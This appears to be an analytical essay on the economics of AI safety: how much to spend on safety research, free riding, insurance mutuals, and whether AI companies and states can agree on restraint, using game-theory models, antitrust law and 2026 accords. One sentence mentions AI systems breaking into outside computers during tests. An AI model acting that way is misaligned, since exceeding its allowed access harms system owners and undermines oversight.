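Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6 percent of its AI research and development compute from July 13 to 20, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The estimate covers one week at one company, which decided for itself what counted as safety work. Gan cites two larger numbers, but neither measures actual spending. In 2023 OpenAI pledged to devote 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then to aligning superintelligent AI over four years. In 2024 Bengio and other researchers called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use.

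Evidence from outside the companies is also incomplete. Concordia AI counted 57 Chinese papers on frontier AI safety in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). Other Chinese AI research may have grown just as fast, so safety's share may not have risen. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that major donors to safety research hold much of their wealth in AI, so a crash in the industry could cut their giving. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander, describes a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers in which 72 percent said safety research should have a higher priority. These sources don't give total spending by governments or foundations, or the number of people who work on safety.

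In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones starts from the roughly $10 million that American agencies use as the value of a life. At that value, removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's gross domestic product (GDP) per person, about $85,000.

However, spending may remove only part of the risk. Jones's baseline assumes a one-time extinction risk of 1 percent after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. The baseline also places no value on future generations. Under these assumptions, the best amount to spend is 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. The table shows how the results differ when one assumption changes.

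| Change to Jones's baseline | Best yearly spending (share of GDP) |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| The initial risk is 0.5 percent, not 1 percent | 8.3% |
| Spending can remove at most a fifth of the risk, not half | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk, not half | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million, not $10 million | 8.3% |
| Society also values one future generation as large as today's | 29.5% |

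Jones also ran 10 million simulations that drew the main assumptions from wide ranges. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the runs and zero in 33 percent, because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it. The result depends heavily on how well spending works, and Jones assumed a range for this instead of estimating it from data. If spending were a fifth as effective as in his baseline, the best amount would be zero.

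Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, are more confident, calling current underinvestment "colossal". They calculate that even at low estimates of the risk, society should be willing to give up at least 10 percent of consumption every year to avoid it. But they assume the payment would remove the risk entirely, so their calculation estimates what safety would be worth without showing how much spending could improve it.

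Anthropic's 6 percent is a share of one company's research compute, so it can't be compared directly with Jones's 8.1 percent of GDP. His figure also covers any spending that reduces the risk, not only research. Safety research itself is hard to measure because, as Gan notes, legitimate safety work can also make models more capable.

Companies might spend little on safety research for reasons other than free riding. They might think the risk is small, or they might lack promising projects or qualified researchers. Better evidence of free riding would be companies spending less on work their rivals can copy than on equally useful work they can keep to themselves, or cutting back when a rival publishes more. For now, the case for underinvestment rests more on incentives than on spending data, and I think it is strongest for research that mainly protects people outside the company.

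### Paying for shared research

Public grants deal with free riding inside a country, because taxes make everyone contribute. Jones raises the possibility of taxing GPUs, the chips used to train and run AI models, to fund safety research. Such a tax would fall most heavily on the biggest users of compute. But other countries can use published results, so each government has some reason to let others pay, as small NATO members did in Olson and Zeckhauser's account. A country with enough at stake might still fund the research alone.

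Companies might respond to public research by doing less of their own. In Tsoy's model, companies cut their own training when the provider does more, but total effective training never falls. Tsoy suggests subsidizing the provider and recovering part of the cost by taxing the companies that benefit.

Grants also need to fund useful research. Bengio and colleagues note that companies have more capable models than the ones they release. Outside researchers may therefore be unable to study the systems that matter most. *Position* calls on companies to release small models, which would help if findings from them carry over to large ones. Esposito and Zhang recommend sustained public or quasi-public funding for benchmarks, with open procedures but protected questions.

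Insurance could make AI companies pay for safety research themselves. Trout, who works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, proposes requiring frontier developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. Trout argues that developers do too little safety research because it has high upfront costs and rivals also benefit from the results. A mutual covering every developer would pay for an accident at any of them, so it would gain from research that made them all safer, and it could fund that research from premiums. Like a closed shop, the mandate would stop a developer from benefiting from the research without paying for it. Trout would also bar a developer from relying on an insurer that it alone owns, which would have little reason to fund research that helps rivals.

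Insured companies may take less care, so the mutual would have to monitor them closely. It would fund research only if it expected the research to reduce its claims. Once a disaster exceeds the policy limit, further damage costs the insurer nothing, and nobody could file a claim after human extinction. Developers in countries without the mandate could still use the published results for free. Insurance is therefore better suited to accidents that a mutual could pay for, while research on the worst outcomes would still need public money.

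## Restraint in AI development: can companies and states agree?

A government can fund safety research that is just as useful even if other governments fund none, but restraint is more fragile. If several companies slow the development of their most capable models, the lower risk is an inclusive good because everyone benefits, including companies that don't slow down. But market share and strategic advantage are exclusive goods, so a company or country that refuses to slow down can take what the others give up, as a firm outside an output agreement takes its rivals' sales. It may also build the dangerous system that the others were trying to avoid.

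### How contributions combine

The harm one holdout does depends on how separate efforts combine. The economist Jack Hirshleifer (1983) imagined an island where each resident builds a sea wall along his own stretch of coast. A flood comes in over the lowest wall, so everyone's safety depends on the resident who does least. For some other goods, only the best single effort counts. In *Why Cooperate?* (2007), Scott Barrett, an economist who studies treaties, applied these distinctions to global problems. Slowing climate change depends on the total of all countries' emissions cuts. Eradicating smallpox required success in every country, including the one with the weakest health service. Deflecting an asteroid would take only one capable country.

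In some safety research, one company can discover a method and publish it for all, but restraint works differently. Economists have modeled it in two ways. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, adds up the danger from every company, so each one that slows down reduces the total. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, assume that the danger depends on how far the most capable model is ahead of safety measures. If one company races ahead, a rival that slows down doesn't reduce the risk.

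Both patterns probably occur. Smaller accidents, such as AI systems breaking into outside computers during tests, add up across companies. For a catastrophe that a single system could cause, much depends on how unequal the companies' risks are. Suppose one company has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and three others have a 1 percent chance each. If the three careful companies stopped work entirely, the total risk would fall only from about 17.5 to 15 percent.

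### A prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game?

Two companies, A and B, can each restrain development or race. In both tables, A's payoff comes first, and a higher number is better. The first table shows a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does better by racing, whatever the other does.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

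The second is an assurance game. Only the payoff from racing alone has changed, from 4 to 2.

| Assurance game | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the dilemma, A would race even if it were certain that B had stopped, so restraint requires a penalty for racing of more than 1, or more than 2 if inspectors catch only half of violations. In the assurance game, A will show restraint without a penalty if it is confident enough that B will too. If the chance that B shows restraint is p, A expects 3p from restraint and 2p + (1 − p) from racing, so restraint is better whenever p is above one half. Verification could provide that confidence.

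People often call the AI race a prisoner's dilemma based on evidence that fits both tables. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes a July 2026 petition in which more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked Washington to back an international framework for slowing AI development. The signatories said no company could slow down alone. That claim fits both games, because a company that restrains alone gets 0 in either one. The games differ in whether a company would still race if it knew its rivals had slowed down.

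*The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025) argues that AI developers would race even if their rivals held back, and that AI is harder to control than nuclear weapons were, partly because compliance is hard to verify. However, its framework assumes that racing is always the more advantageous choice, which is the point in dispute. In a June 2026 essay, Anthropic described preferences that fit an assurance game, saying it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. The statement is weak evidence of those preferences, since a company in a prisoner's dilemma would also want its rivals to believe it would reciprocate.

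### What the models predict

Gan's model supports the case for enforcement. In it, three companies race through the period in which AI comes to surpass human scientists, and a one-year lead multiplies a company's odds of winning against a rival by 2.5. Racing takes 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. The common rule that is best for the three companies together lengthens the period to 69 months and lowers the chance to 6 percent. If only one company follows the rule, its rivals slow down partway and the chance falls to 57 percent, achieving 27 percent of the common rule's benefit. A voluntary pledge would not hold, because each company would gain by speeding up again.

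These numbers are illustrative. The 75 percent comes from a published scenario. The rule is nearly a halt, leaving 0.06 percent of compute for making models more capable. If the rule can delay the companies by at most 12 months, the chance of catastrophe falls only to 47 percent.

Gan also finds that companies would slow to the coordinated pace if they all published their capability research immediately. No company could then get ahead, so the exclusive good would disappear. In practice, companies publish late and keep some work private. Foreign rivals could also read whatever they published.

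In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two companies choose how fast to develop while safety improves at a steady speed g, measured as a fraction of the fastest possible development. A company's profit grows at rate α with its own progress and shrinks at rate β with its rival's, and a disaster would end both companies' profits. They find that the type of game depends on whether the hazard from racing is above or below two cutoffs, (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α. With g = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.

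| Hazard from racing | What can last |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Racing only, which both companies prefer |
| Between 0.5 and 1 | Either racing or restraint, though both prefer restraint |
| Above 1 | Restraint, but not unconditional racing |

The middle row is an assurance game. In the top row, the companies have nothing to agree on, but the public might still want them to slow down, since the model includes only the companies' own losses. Faster safety progress means restraint can last at much lower levels of risk. If g rises to 0.9, the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain, because a company that hides its newest models can build a larger lead before its rival responds. At intermediate risk, restraint lasts only if the rival responds quickly.

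*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the bleaker conclusion that the size of a shared disaster has no effect on the decision to race. Every company bears the loss whoever goes first, so the loss cancels out when a company compares going first with letting a rival do so. This follows if someone is sure to go ahead and the danger is the same whoever does, but not if one company's restraint can persuade another to hold back, as in the middle row.

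University of Chicago research on the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across a wide range of mental tasks, has elements of both views. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, when the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. A firm that dropped out would still suffer if a catastrophe happened, so it may as well try to win. But *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* explains that if one firm can convincingly commit to moving slowly, its rivals should slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. Gan is less hopeful, because in that model the rivals' response depends on how large the prize is and how many companies compete for it.

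The Chicago model also implies that limiting chips or other resources can make the race less safe when there are few firms, because each firm then has less to devote to safety.

### Are there few enough companies to bargain?

If only a few companies matter, they may be able to bargain as an intermediate group. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argues that the companies themselves may hold much of the power to prevent a race to the bottom. They could test one another's models, share accident reports and agree to pause if a model crosses a safety threshold.

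Restraint is harder to sustain among more companies when one holdout can spoil the result. Suppose each company is 90 percent likely to restrain, and a company benefits from restraint only if all the others restrain too. With three companies, the chance that both of the others restrain is 81 percent, well above the 50 percent threshold in the assurance game. With seven companies, the chance that all the others restrain is 53 percent. With eight, it is 48 percent, which is below the threshold, so nobody restrains.

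Gan's calculations use three leading companies, but Axios reports that Chinese models anyone can download are catching up. It also reports that American companies and officials fear a slowdown at home would give China the lead.

The size of the group therefore depends on how long the restraint is meant to last. The leaders might manage a pause of a few weeks on their own. A year-long slowdown would probably also require the companies catching up with them, including Chinese ones, to take part, unless those companies rely so much on copying the leaders that they would slow down as well. This larger group is probably still small by Olson's standards, but its members are in two rival countries.

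### The ozone and climate treaties

Countries have faced a similar problem with pollution. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. It could take effect only once at least 11 countries, accounting for two-thirds of world consumption of these chemicals, had ratified it. Members restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out, and from 1990 a fund helped poorer members pay for the change. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined. They have phased out about 99 percent of the controlled chemicals, and scientists expect the ozone layer to recover over most of the world by about 2040.

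The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 limited greenhouse gas emissions only for industrialized countries. The United States never ratified it, and Canada withdrew after falling far behind its target. A country that missed its target was supposed to make up the shortfall plus 30 percent in the next period, but it could avoid this by leaving, and the treaty had no trade penalties. Most countries that stayed met their targets, helped by the collapse of heavy industry in eastern Europe. Even so, the world's carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose by about half between 1990 and 2012.

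In the payoff tables, a trade penalty can turn the dilemma into the assurance game. Suppose a country that restrains can impose a loss of 2 on one that races. A country that races alone then gets 2 instead of 4, while two racing countries still get 1 each because neither imposes the penalty.

Good design was only part of the reason for Montreal's success. Barrett's *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) cites an American government estimate that the United States would gain about $1.4 trillion from carrying out the protocol alone, at a cost of about $21 billion. That made the ozone group a privileged one. Few companies made the chemicals, and substitutes were being developed. AI has no obvious substitute, and whoever leads in it expects large profits.

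Withholding advanced chips is the nearest equivalent to the Montreal Protocol's trade penalty, since countries that control the supply could refuse to sell to anyone who won't restrain AI development. But the United States already limits chip sales to China. A penalty that applies whatever China does gives it no reason to cooperate, so the threat would work only if China could get the limits relaxed by showing restraint.

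### From one company to an industry

In September 2026, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed building up restraint in three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of development, with government support where the law requires it.
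3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its rivals. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it said that six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had begun this work. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors in November.

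A company can let in evaluators even if its rivals don't, because it gives up little by doing so and doesn't lose customers to them, as it might by slowing down. In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, evaluators could also shorten the time a company can hide its progress, but only if they told rivals how fast it was moving, which checking safety practices does not require.

The second step runs into antitrust law. The Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade, and when competitors agree to limit output, courts usually condemn the deal without considering its justification. The law deliberately leaves rivals in a prisoner's dilemma over prices, because customers gain when a cartel fails. Felstead (2026) points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a joint pause has the form of such a deal. Firm commitments, notice to rivals, verification and consequences for cheating would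 all help a pause hold, but they would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement exists.

Felstead compares versions of a plan by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, under which developers pause similar work after one company's model fails a test for dangerous abilities. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, the antitrust risk is low, but companies have little assurance that others will pause too. A formal agreement carries the highest risk, and separate contracts with a shared auditor fall in between. Citing safety might not protect the companies in court, since the Supreme Court rejected that argument when engineers used it to justify a ban on competitive bidding. A law that required every developer to stop at a certain threshold would largely solve the antitrust problem, because companies would be obeying the law rather than conspiring.

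On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI and two other developers, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown, according to the Associated Press. Even a weak case of this kind could discourage companies from discussing the details needed to verify a pause.

On September 29, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the accord's four layers: internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor and an independent committee of the board. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies later agreed to hire their auditors by December 31 and to have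 minimum standards for their controls by January 31, 2027. The companies set no date for the auditors to finish their work.

The accord is voluntary, has no penalties and puts no limit on speed. Audits might achieve little without such a limit. In Gan's model, if every company raised safety research from 5 to 25 percent of its compute, the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75 to about 54 percent, because the companies would give up part of the added safety by racing faster. With a common rule on speed, the same increase would lower the chance of catastrophe to about 4 percent.

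### Critics of the companies' proposals

*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as industry self-regulation. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start". Critics have warned that government limits on AI could mainly protect the companies already in the lead.

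The companies do have something to gain. Amodei writes that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work without taking away their commercial advantage or the United States' lead. A plan that preserves the current ranking suits whoever is ahead and offers less to a smaller company or China. But self-interest doesn't show that a proposal is bad. In both payoff tables, each company would rather have a rule that binds everyone than a race, and Bueno de Mesquita gives this as a reason firms might sincerely ask for regulation. The details of a rule matter more than the motive for proposing it, especially whether it would bind the leaders as tightly as newcomers.

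### Agreements between states

International agreements have gone less far. Amodei welcomed steps by the White House to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could keep an accident from turning into a crisis, and honest reports might build some trust. But it can't show either country how fast the other is developing AI.

On November 9, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web reported that the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The two leading AI powers, the United States and China, did not sign, nor did Google and Meta. The Montreal Protocol, by contrast, took effect only after ratification by countries that accounted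 for two-thirds of world consumption of the chemicals it controlled.

Starting with democracies has its own drawback. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* argues that those expected to follow rules should help make them, and that the nuclear nonproliferation treaty and its inspection system were built for rivals as well as friends. It concedes that verification is harder in some other fields. Talks on inspections for biological weapons collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft.

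### Monitoring, penalties and a say in the rules

Ostrom's design principles came from villages and fisheries, but they help identify what the 2026 arrangements lack.

| Arrangement | Monitoring | Penalties | Who shapes the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | Outside staff with ongoing access | None set, though evaluators can publish criticism | Anthropic |
| White House accord | An auditor that each company hires | None | Six companies and the administration |
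| Paris Call | Outside testing "where appropriate" | None | Six countries and ten companies |

Monitoring has advanced furthest. Still, the monitors Ostrom studied were users or answered to the users. An auditor that a company chooses and pays may worry about losing the contract if it is too strict. An auditor that answered to all the companies together would have more reason to catch violations, and its reports would reassure each company about the others.

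None of the three arrangements has graduated penalties. A common body could start by publishing the name of a company that missed an audit, then inspect it more often, and finally restrict its access to chips. Small first penalties suit minor breaches, such as a late report. They suit a secret attempt to build a forbidden model much less well, because one such violation might do permanent harm, unlike one extra cow on a village pasture.

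Most of the loss from an AI catastrophe would fall on people who had no part in negotiating these arrangements, many of them in countries that had not signed. The companies and governments involved would bear only part of it. In Törbel, by contrast, the villagers who made the rules for their pasture also bore the loss if those rules failed.
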